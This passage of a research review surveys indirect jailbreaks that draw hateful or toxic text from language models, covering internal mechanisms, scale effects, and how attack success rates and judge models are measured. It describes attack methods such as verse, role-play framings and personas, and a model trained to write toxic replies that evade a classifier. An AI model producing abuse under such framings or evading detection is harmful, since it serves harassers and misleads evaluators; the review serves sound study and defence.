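The vocabulary result agrees with the experiment by Golchin and Wetter, who raised success rates sharply by removing "triggering cues" without writing any verse. It favours a rather crude form of mismatched generalisation, in which the model has learned to refuse certain words more than certain purposes. But the figures are rough because there were only 30 pairs, and five out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 34%.

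### What attention patterns can show

In the second half of the study, Sorokoletova and colleagues examined attention, the mechanism that determines how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it writes a new one. They recorded the attention weights over the first 50 tokens of each reply, then averaged them for each combination of three phases of writing, four groups of layers and six kinds of token in the prompt, such as figurative language, harmful content and punctuation. This reduced each prompt to 3 × 4 × 6 = 72 numbers.

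They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on those numbers. One probe distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Two others predicted whether the reply would be unsafe, with only 67.3% accuracy within prose and 65.8% within verse, where guessing would be right roughly half the time. More complex classifiers did no better.

The researchers interpret their results as showing that the model easily detects the poetic format, but that this detection is largely separate from whatever leads it to refuse. The low safety scores partly support the claim that the two are separate. The 98.5% is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers labelled the figurative words in each prompt before computing the 72 numbers. A plain request with no figurative words would presumably stand out however the model processed it. The strongest clue to the format was punctuation, which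 differs between verse and prose.

The study is also limited because the researchers switched off the model's reasoning mode and tested no other model. They note a long dispute about whether attention explains behaviour at all. Jain and Wallace (2019) showed that very different attention patterns can produce the same prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) answered that attention does carry explanatory information when the alternative patterns are realistic. A probe may fail on attention patterns because they are the wrong place to look, and Sorokoletova and colleagues themselves suspect that much of the safety-relevant computation happens elsewhere.

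### Harm that registers without a refusal

Other researchers have studied the internal states that attention connects. At each layer, these states are long lists of numbers, one list for each token. A "direction" is a pattern in those numbers that grows stronger when some concept is present. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction that controls refusal, and many researchers took it to represent harmfulness too.

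Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal. Strengthening the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Strengthening the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of whether the instruction was harmful. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it. This seems to be common. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites a finding by Zou and colleagues (2023) that models correctly represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks.

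*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* traced this process through a prompt. Its researchers took harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, which cover many kinds of harm, and paired each with a benign request on the same topic. They put both into four framings, including a scholarly threat analysis and a historical case study, and tested them on four open models. Without the framings, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and benchmark. With them, average refusal rates fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

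For each pair, the researchers measured the difference between the model's states for the harmful and the benign request. If **r** is that difference without the framing and **δ** is the difference with it, their score is essentially

$$\rho = \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means that the framing leaves the original contrast at full strength, and 0 means that none of it remains. The score was measured at the words of the request and at the last tokens before the answer begins. For the AdvBench prompts that got past refusal, the score in late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 just before the answer. When the model refused despite the framing, the score just before the answer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30.

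The models still distinguished harmful from benign requests under the framing, but the distinction was much weaker in their internal states at the point where the answer starts. Editing those states restored refusal, in some settings completely, which suggests that the weaker distinction helps cause the drop in refusal. However, the edits were imprecise, and one of them raised refusals of benign requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The main comparison is also flawed, because in three of the four models the plain prompts had a standard system message that the framed prompts lacked. The fourth model, Gemma, had no such message in either condition and showed the same pattern.

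The study also measured how much each part of a framing contributes by adding parts one at a time to the same harmful request. Adding a scenario to closing instructions (the task, the rules and the output format) raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points on average. Adding those instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7 points, and adding a persona to both raised it by only 12.4 points.

This is some of the better evidence for competing objectives. The harmful request was stated openly, the models still detected its harm, and the most influential part of the framing was the part that models are most directly trained to obey. But the evidence doesn't rule out a failure of generalisation, because safety training may have taught these models to detect harm in any setting but to refuse only in familiar ones.

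One of the four models was Qwen3-14B, the model used in the poetry study, again with its reasoning mode off. Editing its states before the answer changed how often it refused. Role play may not work the same way as verse, but the result strengthens the suspicion that the attention probes were applied in the wrong place.

In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) suggest that a story could weaken refusal by activating features that suppress the ones responsible for it. Features are small components of a model's activity that respond to particular content. A safety feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt triggers it or because other active features suppress it.

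In one study, researchers had a program rewrite refused requests until the models complied, and compared the same features before and after. In five open models with between one and eight billion parameters, suppression of the most relevant safety features rose two- to fourfold, and the activity of those features fell by up to 80%. Strengthening the suppressing features without changing the prompt also increased compliance. The study uses a story as an illustration, but the rewrites used many sorts of framing, so it doesn't establish that fiction in particular works this way.

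Kumar and Ahuja doubt that one mechanism covers every case. In individual successful jailbreaks, they replaced small parts of the model's internal state with the corresponding parts from the plain, refused request until the model refused again. In a Llama model this took six replacements on average, while earlier methods usually failed even after 20. In early layers the most important replacements were at the words of the request, and in later layers they were almost all at punctuation and the tokens just before the answer, which is roughly where *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* found the signal fading. *HARC* (2026) also points to several mechanisms, reporting that some classes of attack suppress the harmfulness direction and others the refusal direction, before the model writes any tokens.

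If that is right, the correct explanation may depend on the attack. Euphemism could work mainly by making harm harder to detect, and a persona mainly by making the model less likely to refuse when it does detect harm. None of these internal studies tested toxic language separately, so for abusive text this remains a guess.

### Are larger models easier to fool?

Mismatched generalisation could leave more capable models more exposed, because a model has to understand a disguised request before it can answer it. Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would fix neither this problem nor competing objectives, because competing objectives come from what developers train for and each new ability adds something for safety training to cover.

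*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025) applied this idea to figurative language in tests of 25 models. It reported a "scale paradox", in which smaller models resisted verse better than larger ones from the same company. One suggested reason is that small models can't decode the metaphors. Another is that they refuse strange prompts by default.

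OpenAI's GPT-5 family fits the claim, since its smaller models gave fewer unsafe answers to requests written as verse. On 20 hand-picked poems, the nano, mini and full-size versions gave zero, one and two unsafe answers, differences too small to establish a trend. A larger test of 1,200 AILuminate requests turned into verse is more convincing, with unsafe answer rates of 1.5%, 3.7% and 6.1%, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5 also did better than the larger Claude models.

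Other families in the same data don't fit the trend of larger models failing more often. The 20-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss failed 23.3% of the time, and the 120-billion-parameter version failed 8.9% of the time. Qwen3's 32-billion-parameter model failed more often than the larger Qwen3-Max. Llama 4 Scout also failed more often than the larger Maverick, although verse raised their failure rates by almost the same amount. Three sizes of Gemini 2.5 each failed about 65% of the time. On the hand-picked poems, Grok 4 failed less often than the lighter Grok 4 Fast, although the paper says the Grok family follows the trend.

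A bigger problem for the decoding explanation is that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 can presumably interpret metaphors at least as well as DeepSeek V3.1, yet verse worked on them only about 6% and 5% of the time, compared with about 77% for DeepSeek V3.1. The paper reports that the company behind a model predicted vulnerability better than size or capability did, which points to differences in safety training.

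The poetry study's scoring also hides evidence needed to test the hypothesis, because it counts both refusals and vague or irrelevant replies as safe. A cautious model should refuse, while a model that fails to understand a poem should give a vague or irrelevant reply. Wei and colleagues used a separate "unclear" label, so they could tell that GPT-3.5 Turbo hadn't understood the encoded requests. For role play, however, they found that the more capable GPT-4 was less vulnerable. A well-known persona prompt worked on 75% of requests with GPT-4 and 97% with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

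*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that failure rates did not consistently rise or fall with size among small open models. Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters failed more often than Llama 3.1 with 8 billion (30.8% against 18.4%), but much less often than Mistral with 7 billion (62.0%). All these tests mix several kinds of harm.

The claim is probably true in the narrow sense that a model can't carry out a request it can't read. This matters for ciphers and very weak models, but it matters little for ordinary framings, since any current model can follow a short story or a polite euphemism.

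### When complying is a defensible reading

Complying with a request for toxic language may sometimes be a reasonable application of the rules, although the explanations above treat it as a malfunction. Rules such as AILuminate's allow a novelist's villain to be hateful, and a harasser can send the same prompt as the novelist.

A simple cost calculation shows why this matters more for abuse than for weapons. Let *p* be the probability that the user means harm, given everything in the prompt. Let $C_h$ be the cost of helping a harmful user and $C_r$ the cost of refusing an honest one. Refusing is the better choice when $p\,C_h > (1-p)\,C_r$, or equivalently when

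$$p > \frac{C_r}{C_r + C_h}$$

Suppose a fictional framing lowers *p*, the probability that the user means harm, from 0.9 to 0.1, because many honest people write fiction. If helping a harasser is four times as bad as refusing a novelist, the model should refuse only when *p* is above 0.2, so it should now comply. If the request is for a nerve agent and helping is 9,999 times as bad, the threshold is 0.0001 and the model should refuse with or without the framing. These numbers are invented, but the threshold really is much lower for a nerve agent than for abusive text. A framing can also lower $C_h$, the harm of wrongly helping, for abusive text, because the harm words do depends partly on their context.

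Scoring rules written mainly for dangerous instructions work badly for toxic language. The poetry study labels a reply unsafe if it meets any of five conditions, four of which concern instructions, technical details, advice or workarounds that help someone do harm. A hateful speech contains none of these, so it would usually have to fall under the remaining condition, "affirmative or compliant engagement with a harmful request". Applying that condition requires already having decided whether the framed request was harmful, which is the question in dispute.

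If ambiguity explained most of the failures, framing should weaken refusal more for hate than for weapons, but the evidence is mixed. In the poetry study, verse raised unsafe answers by 34 points for hate and 38 for indiscriminate weapons. With MLCommons's own jailbreaks, unsafe answers rose more for hate than for any of the other eleven categories, but only by about two points more than for weapons. Verse isn't a very good test because, unlike a story or a moderation task, it doesn't give anyone an honest reason to want abusive text.

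Ambiguity is also only a limited excuse for a toxic reply. It doesn't justify answering a euphemistic request whose only sensible meaning is an attack on a real group. And the excuse weakens as a conversation goes on. For example, a user who asks for a villain's speech, then asks for it again without the villain, has removed most of the doubt about their intent.

Researchers could measure how many failures are defensible by showing human raters the framed prompt without the plain request behind it and asking what the user probably wants. If most raters think the request is honest, the model's compliance is weak evidence of a flaw in its safety training.

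## How is toxic output measured, and how far can the scores be trusted?

Most figures for indirect attacks are attack success rates, and an attack success rate (ASR) is only as good as the labels behind it. It is the share of attempts whose output a labeller judges to violate the rule being tested. For *n* attempts, where $x_i$ is the plain request and $y_i$ is the output,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Judge}(y_i, x_i)$$

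The Judge function returns 1 if an output is a violation and 0 otherwise. A toxicity classifier, a judge model or human raters can do the labelling. A classifier scores the text, usually from 0 to 1, and the tester chooses a cut-off to turn the score into a yes or no. A judge model reads the output, usually with the request and a written rule, and returns a verdict or a grade. Human raters each label the output, and the tester has to decide how to combine their labels when they disagree.

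Even with perfect labels, the way testers count attempts can change the result. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many studies try each request several times and count a success if any output violates the rule. If one try succeeds with probability *p*, at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. A request that works on 1% of tries therefore has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. One study allowed 392 tries for its own method and one for a rival method.

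Chouldechova and colleagues also sent Llama 2 7B plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a setting that makes its output very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one output counted as a success. The best jailbreak for that model in an earlier comparison had reached 88%, with a different judge. An attack that gets 50 tries should therefore be compared with a baseline prompt that also gets 50. Both figures mix several kinds of harm, but this applies equally to toxic language.

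### Toxicity classifiers and the end of Perspective API

Perspective API, made by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, has been the standard toxicity classifier since 2017, but it will run only until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw stopped taking requests for access in February and won't help users move to another tool.

In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the Perspective API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models. The toxicity scores reported by Gehman and colleagues, Narayan and colleagues, and Liu and colleagues all came from it. Hartmann and colleagues have archived its scores for 5.9 million texts, so researchers can look up those scores after the shutdown, but they won't be able to score new outputs for comparison.

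Hartmann and colleagues explain that a Perspective score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming that half of all texts are. It doesn't measure severity, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean a text is twice as toxic as one that scores 0.4. Liu and colleagues' report that a persona made output more than 40 times as toxic is based on a ratio of two confidence scores. The 16.5-fold rise in GPT-4 Turbo's mean score in the program-call study likewise shows a large increase in the classifier's confidence, not a 16-fold increase in how abusive the outputs were.

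The scores also changed over time because Jigsaw retrained the classifier, and it did not publish version numbers. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study that rescored the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues' collection of half-sentences. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models in a well-known benchmark. Toxicity figures from different years may therefore differ even if the models behaved identically.

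Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its published documentation didn't mention. This flaw matters particularly for framed attacks. If a model writes a story that opens with two paragraphs about the weather and has hateful speech on the second page, a tester who submits the whole story gets a score based only on the opening.

Developers have also used Perspective to remove toxic text from training data and then to score the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly rates a dialect as toxic, a model that has learned to avoid that dialect gets a better score.

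The replacements also have problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation service while keeping the same model name. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels where possible, or open classifiers with the exact version recorded.

### How a judge's errors change the success rate

Suppose 5% of a model's outputs violate the rule, and a judge model catches 90% of violations but wrongly flags 10% of safe outputs. Among 1,000 outputs, the judge flags 45 of the 50 violations and 95 of the 950 safe outputs. That makes 140 flagged outputs, so the measured ASR is 14%, nearly three times the true rate. About two-thirds of the flagged outputs are safe.

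Write α for the true rate, TPR for the share of violations that the judge catches, and FPR for the share of safe outputs that it wrongly flags. On average, the measured rate is

$$\text{ASR} = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Solving for α recovers the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}} = \frac{0.14-0.10}{0.90-0.10} = 0.05$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) takes this correction from Rogan and Gladen (1978), who used it to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. The judge in the example overstates true rates below 50% and understates those above it.

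The tester has to estimate TPR and FPR from a human-labelled sample, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. If the sample contains 100 violations and 100 safe outputs, Lee and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the corrected estimate of 5% runs from zero to about 11%, which is hardly informative. With 1,000 safe outputs instead of 100, the interval narrows to roughly 2% to 9%. When violations are rare, labelling more safe outputs helps most, because most of the errors come from them.

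The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled sample and in the test, but a framing can make them differ. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 10% of safe answers to plain requests but 30% of safe stories, because stories have villains. If the true rate is 5% in both cases, the measured ASR rises from 14% for plain requests to 33% for stories, so the framing seems to work even though it has no effect. Correcting the 33% with the error rates for plain answers gives 29%, still far above the true 5%.

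*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) analyses the same problem in comparisons between models, where the judge's error rates may differ from one model to another. The mismatch causes larger errors as TPR and FPR get closer together. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two equally vulnerable systems whose measured rates are 60% and 46%, even though the judge is 80% accurate on both. A tester therefore needs separate human labels for framed and unframed outputs, and preferably for each model.

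Repeated tries make false alarms much more common. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of safe outputs, and its errors are independent, a model that never violates the rule will still be marked as failing about 65% of requests when the tester allows ten tries at each.

### How accurate are judge models in practice?

Estimates of automated evaluators' accuracy range from over 90% to little better than chance, mainly because researchers test the evaluators on very different outputs. In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) compared six automated evaluators with human labels, using the same judge model for the five that needed one. On 400 responses, some of them refusals, the best evaluator agreed with the humans 92.3% of the time and wrongly flagged 5.8% of failed attacks as successful.

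A second set contained 330 responses and no refusals. On this set, an evaluator called JailbreakBench was 85.5% accurate, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged were successful attacks. Accuracy can be high despite these false positives because most of the responses were failed attacks.

Evaluators can also underestimate the attack success rate (ASR). On 600 human-labelled responses about weapons and hacking, the evaluators used by *AI Security Leaderboard* had a false-positive rate of 2.3% but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. With those error rates, the measured ASR is too low whenever the true rate is above about 9%.

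*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports far worse results. It compared four judge models with 6,642 human labels on responses to attacks and found that the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. But the humans labelled only outputs that another judge had flagged. This leaves out plain refusals, which any judge gets right, so the result describes hard cases rather than a typical test. The paper also contradicts itself on how many of the flagged outputs were harmful. It gives the number as 1,437 and the share as 78%, but 1,437 is 22% of the total.

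The study found that for several kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. This is worrying even for ordinary tests, because many researchers take a majority vote among judge models, which helps only if the judges make different mistakes.

Each of the three studies either mixes several kinds of harm or leaves out hate, so none of their error rates can be used in the correction for toxic language.

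### Abusive words without abuse, and abuse without abusive words

There is no test for contempt like the one a chemist can apply to a poison recipe, so the labeller has to interpret the text. Toxic words are a poor guide because they also appear in quotation, fiction and counterspeech, where they produce false alarms. Perspective scored each text without information about the speaker, the audience or the preceding text, so a victim's testimony and the original insult could get similar scores. A judge model can take the setting into account if the tester supplies it. That helps with a quotation in a history lesson, but the model still needs a rule for deciding when a story is only a pretext for toxic language.

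Toxicity classifiers can miss implicit toxicity. In *Unveiling the Implicit Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Wen, Ke and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to reply to messages that crowdworkers had written to provoke chatbots, and to make the replies toxic without using openly abusive words. Three human annotators labelled each reply, and they judged 56.9% of the replies toxic. The researchers then ran those toxic replies through five classifiers.

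They also trained a smaller model, LLaMA-13B, by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for implicitly toxic replies and penalising it when BAD, one of the five classifiers, detected them. The table shows the percentage of toxic texts that each classifier missed, with two older collections for comparison.

| Source of the toxic texts | Perspective API | OpenAI Moderation | ToxiGen classifier | BAD classifier | Davinci003 |
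|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly offensive tweets | 14.1 | 73.2 | 14.4 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| ToxiGen, an implicit hate dataset | 72.3 | 67.9 | 34.0 | 20.9 | 9.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 96.7 | 96.7 | 75.1 | 64.1 | 58.5 |
| LLaMA-13B after training | 99.6 | 97.8 | 82.5 | 90.2 | 62.9 |

Wen and colleagues call these percentages attack success rates, but they are the shares of toxic texts that got past a classifier. The ASR defined above is the share of attempts that produce a violation, so the 90.2% can't be compared with a jailbreak success rate.

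A classifier-based ASR can badly understate implicit toxicity. Perspective detected only 3.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's toxic replies. With no false positives, it would have reported a toxicity rate of about 2%, while the annotators found 57%. The correction formula is little help here because TPR is so close to zero that a tiny error in FPR greatly distorts the corrected rate.

OpenAI's classifier also missed 73% of the openly offensive tweets, so its misses may have been due more to a high cut-off than to subtle language. Also, not all of the replies were hate speech. About a third of GPT-3.5 Turbo's toxic replies involved unfairness or discrimination, and another third insulted the user.

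Better training examples could narrow the gap. Wen and colleagues trained a new classifier partly on 4,000 human-labelled toxic replies from the two models, and it caught 82.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's toxic replies, compared with 35.9% for the BAD classifier. That comparison covers only toxic texts, so it doesn't show how many harmless replies the new classifier would flag. All of these classifiers are from 2023 or earlier. Current language models are much better at interpreting text, so the miss rates shouldn't be applied to judge models built on them.

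A more recent result is consistent with this, though the difference is small. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) tested DExperts, a method that steers a model away from toxic words as it generates text. All outputs were rated safe on prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, compared with 98.5% on implicit hate prompts from ToxiGen. If the scoring tool also tended to miss implicit toxicity, the 98.5% figure is too high.

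### Rubrics written for instructions

A judge model needs a rubric, a written rule for what counts as a violation, and many rubrics are better suited to judging instructions than insults. Of the six evaluators Mu tested, StrongReject scores answers by how specific and convincing they are, while JADES, the most accurate, splits the request into smaller questions and checks how well the response answers each. Both methods make sense for a request to build something, but a two-line slur may be exactly what the attacker wanted even though it is neither specific nor informative. HarmBench, another of the six, checks whether the response is an instance of a described behaviour, which seems to fit hate speech better. Mu's ranking may therefore not hold for toxic language.

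The rubric in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* covers hate speech mainly through its condition about "compliant engagement with a harmful request", which depends on whether the model went along with the request. AILuminate's hate rule is instead based on whether the text demeans people for who they are. The two can give opposite verdicts on the same response, as these invented cases show.

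| Output | "Engagement" condition | AILuminate's hate rule |
|---|---|---|
| A polite case for excluding an ethnic group, written on request | Unsafe | Violation |
| A hateful speech by a villain in a story | Unsafe if the judge considers the request harmful | Generally allowed |
| A cheerful "of course", then a bland history of prejudice | Arguably unsafe | No violation |
| A hateful aside in answer to a question about gardening | Safe, since the request was harmless | Violation |

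A rising ASR in the hate category could therefore mean that a model wrote more hate speech, or only that it refused less often. A drop in refusals is worth knowing about, but it doesn't measure toxicity. The poetry study prints two examples of unsafe replies, one about plutonium and the other about a security breach, so they don't show which explanation is right for the hate category.

Five human annotators checked the judge models' labels on 600 outputs, about 1% of the total, and the researchers report "strong agreement" without giving a figure. If the sample was spread evenly over the 12 hazard categories, only about 50 of those outputs concerned hate. Because the annotators used the same rubric as the judges, their agreement suggests that the judges applied the rubric properly, but it can't show that the rubric suits hate speech.

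### When raters disagree

Researchers check classifiers and judge models against human labels, but people disagree about toxicity. Lee and colleagues assume that raters either agree or have a fixed way of settling disputes. For hate speech, this assumption leaves unstated the choice of whose opinion counts.

Suppose 40% of readers find a joke about immigrants demeaning. Three raters chosen at random will label it toxic by majority vote about 35% of the time, so the "true" label depends on who is on the panel. If the 40% are mostly immigrants and the panel has none, the label will almost always be "safe". TPR, FPR and the corrected ASR would then depend on the panel's judgement.

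Hartmann and colleagues cite research finding that raters' demographics and beliefs influence what they call toxic in borderline cases. They argue that scores should reflect how far people agree, so that readers can see when a text is contested. Jigsaw didn't document who its raters were, which makes some of Perspective's biases impossible to explain. In early tests, Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it flagged African-American English too often.

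Perspective's scores also vary with the language of the text. One study found that it gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so a model that switches to Hindi could appear to have become safer. Another study found that Perspective rated German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

Even trained raters working in one language struggle with fine distinctions. Wen and colleagues first compared pairs of replies to decide which was more implicitly toxic, but agreement was low when both replies were openly abusive or neither was, so they sorted replies into three classes instead. The annotators who supplied the final labels were all college students majoring in English. Their agreement was moderate to substantial, but other readers might have classified the replies differently.

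Kumar, Kholkar and colleagues (2024), in *Socio-Culturally Aware Evaluation Framework for LLM-Based Content Moderation*, argue that existing test sets represent many groups poorly. They had GPT-4 Turbo write hateful content about 300 targets, then respond to a sample of it as 19 personas with different ages, religions and nationalities. This gives classifiers more varied text, but simulated personas can't reveal where real communities disagree, so researchers have to ask people in those communities.

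### Does the rewritten prompt still ask for the same thing?

An ASR can also be wrong because the baseline prompts aren't harmful to begin with. Chouldechova and colleagues inspected 160 supposedly harmful requests from a published comparison of jailbreaks and found some that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests in the political activity category, they judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, so a model that answers the other nine hasn't clearly failed.

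Rewriting a request adds another risk, because the new version may ask for something milder. In the poetry study, researchers checked that each poem stayed in the same hazard category as the original request, and discarded fewer than 1%. That check is too weak for hate, because a request for a tirade against a religious group and a request for a poem about the pain of religious hatred can both fall in the hate category, and a model should write the second. If a tenth of the rewrites became harmless in this way and the judge counted every answer as engagement, they could raise the ASR by up to ten percentage points.

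A better check would be to have some raters describe what the rewritten prompt requests and others compare those descriptions with the original request. For hate speech, the comparison should cover the target as well as the topic, since some of Golchin and Wetter's rewrites replaced real groups with invented ones. Judging the output against the original request, as Xu and colleagues do, would also help, because a poem about the pain of hatred would count as a failed attack.

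## How often do indirect attacks work on current models?

When researchers disguised hateful requests as poems, the share that drew an unsafe answer rose from about 5% to about 40% across 25 models. In a later test with other disguises, the share was near 50%, ranging from 16% for one model to 76% for another. Both tests predate the newest models.

### Requests turned into verse

A team at Icaro Lab in Rome released *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* in November 2025. The team used DeepSeek-R1 to turn AILuminate's 1,200 plain requests into poems, then sent both versions of each request once to 25 models from nine developers. Three language models labelled each of the roughly 60,000 outputs by majority vote, and a human check of 600 outputs used 2,100 labels.

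Across all twelve categories, the ASR rose from 8.08% for the plain requests to 43.07% for the poems. In the hate category, it rose from 5.36% to 39.66%. With 100 hate requests and 25 models, each version produced about 2,500 answers, of which roughly 134 were unsafe for the plain requests and about 990 for the poems. These counts are not adjusted for the few poems the researchers discarded.

Every model saw the same 100 requests, so the 2,500 answers are not independent. Even in the worst case, where all the models react to a given poem in the same way, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points either way, so a rise of 34 points is much too large to be chance. Judge error could explain part of the rise. To explain all of it, the judges would have to wrongly flag more than a third of the harmless answers to poems but only about one in twenty of the harmless answers to plain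 requests.

The paper's best-known figure, a 62% success rate, comes from 20 hand-written poems in English and Italian about weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI systems escaping control, none of them about hate. The poem closest to toxic language asks about psychological abuse, and it worked on only 6 of the 25 models, the fewest of any poem. The paper puts hate under "harmful manipulation" when it maps AILuminate's categories to European risk categories, so a reader could easily mistake the manipulation poems for tests of hate speech. The 62% may also be inflated, because a caption calls the poems the "Top 20", which may mean that the researchers picked the most effective ones from a larger set.

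The abstract also reports that verse raised success rates by "up to 18 times". Only Qwen3-Max's rate rose that much, from 2.93% to 55.44% across all kinds of harm. For hate, the combined rate for all the models rose about sevenfold. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave slightly fewer unsafe answers to the poems than to the plain requests.

Queiroz (2025), in *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs*, accepts that the effect is real but criticises how the team measured it. Language models both wrote the 1,200 poems and judged the answers, which Queiroz says risks circularity. The criticism has some force, because DeepSeek-R1 wrote the poems and all three judges, including DeepSeek-R1, were among the models tested. Queiroz adds that the results might reflect the novelty or complexity of the prompts rather than verse itself, and that nobody had independently replicated the study.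 Replication is harder because the team withheld the poems.

The paper has one table of results by model and another by hazard category, but none that combines the two, so it doesn't show how any particular model responded to hateful requests in verse. The same critique is therefore only partly right that the paper lacks detailed data by model and by type of risk.

### MLCommons' own jailbreaks

The closest thing to an independent check comes from MLCommons, which also tests models with its own collection of known jailbreak techniques. The poetry study includes those results by category. Hate had the largest increase, from 11.10% for plain requests to 36.81% with the jailbreaks.

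The unsafe rate for hate rose the most mainly because it started the lowest. It was only the ninth highest of the twelve categories after both the jailbreaks and the poems, so the large rise doesn't show that models are easiest to jailbreak in this category.

According to the poetry paper's table, verse and MLCommons' jailbreaks led to similar overall rates, 43.1% and 39.9%. Verse produced the larger increase because the poetry team's plain requests started at 8%, compared with 20% for MLCommons' plain requests. The paper argues that verse is much more powerful than MLCommons' techniques. Its discussion says those techniques raised the overall rate from about 10% to 20%, but its table shows an increase from 20.11% to 39.93%.

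Both teams used plain AILuminate requests, so the 12-point gap between those starting points must come from the evaluators, the models tested or both. The poetry team warns that the two sets of labels may not be equivalent. If measured rates can differ this much on undisguised requests, small differences between the attacks mean very little.

### Other literary and scholarly disguises

Five months later, Icaro Lab tried framings other than verse. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek V3.2 rewrite AILuminate requests in five forms, including a narrative for literary analysis, a bureaucratic text, a theological debate and a stream-of-consciousness memoir. Each prompt required the model under test to interpret a text, so these framings change the task as well as the genre. The team sent the prompts to 31 models, each as a single message.

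Plain requests succeeded 3.84% of the time, and rewritten ones about 55% of the time. The theological debates worked best, at about 65%, and the memoirs least well, at about 37%. On the question Queiroz raised, this is some evidence that verse isn't necessary and that several other unfamiliar forms work at least as well. It isn't an independent replication, though, because several of the same researchers ran both studies. All three judge models were also, once again, among the models tested.

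The paper's abstract gives a rate of 55.75% for the rewritten prompts as a whole and 65.0% for the most effective form, while the body gives 55.14% and 64.68%. The gap between plain and rewritten prompts is therefore 51.9 points using the abstract's figures and 51.3 using the body's. The simple average of the 31 models' rates is 55.75%, so the lower figure is probably the rate over all outputs pooled, which gives more weight to models with more usable answers. The difference doesn't affect any conclusion here. The list of tested models also includes GPT-5.4 Nano, which has no results, and omits MiniMax M2.7, which has results.

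An appendix breaks down the hate results by model, which the earlier study did not do. The rates range from 15.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 76.1% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with a simple average of about 51% across the 31 models.

The table shows the percentage of answers that the evaluators labelled unsafe in each of the three sets of results, both for hate and for all harms combined.

| Test | Hate, plain | Hate, disguised | All harms, plain | All harms, disguised |
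|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetry study | 5.4 | 39.7 | 8.1 | 43.1 |
| MLCommons' jailbreaks | 11.1 | 36.8 | 20.1 | 39.9 |
| Galisai and colleagues | – | about 51 | 3.8 | about 55 |

In all three, disguised requests for hateful content succeeded slightly less often than disguised requests in general. The agreement makes this finding more credible, since the attacks, the models and some of the judges differed.

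It's less clear how much hateful text the models wrote. Galisai and colleagues showed their judges only the model's response, not the request, and told them to mark a response unsafe when in doubt. Their criteria, like the poetry study's, mostly concern practical help with harm. A cautious judge might therefore flag a neutral explanation of a hateful passage but accept a page of abuse that gives no practical help. The 51% could be too high or too low as a measure of hate speech, and the paper has no human labels for that category to show which.

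### Differences between developers

The averages combine models that nearly always resist disguised requests with models that usually don't. The next table gives results for the nine developers whose models were tested in both Icaro Lab studies. The first two columns of figures are the poetry study's averages for all harms, and the last is the range Galisai and colleagues found for hate alone across each developer's models.

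| Developer | All harms, plain (%) | All harms, verse (%) | Hate, humanities rewrites (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.1 | 5.2 | 16–32 |
| OpenAI | 1.8 | 8.7 | 29–48 |
| xAI | 11.9 | 35.0 | 65–74 |
| Meta | 8.3 | 46.5 | 48–52 |
| Moonshot AI | 6.1 | 52.2 | 65 |
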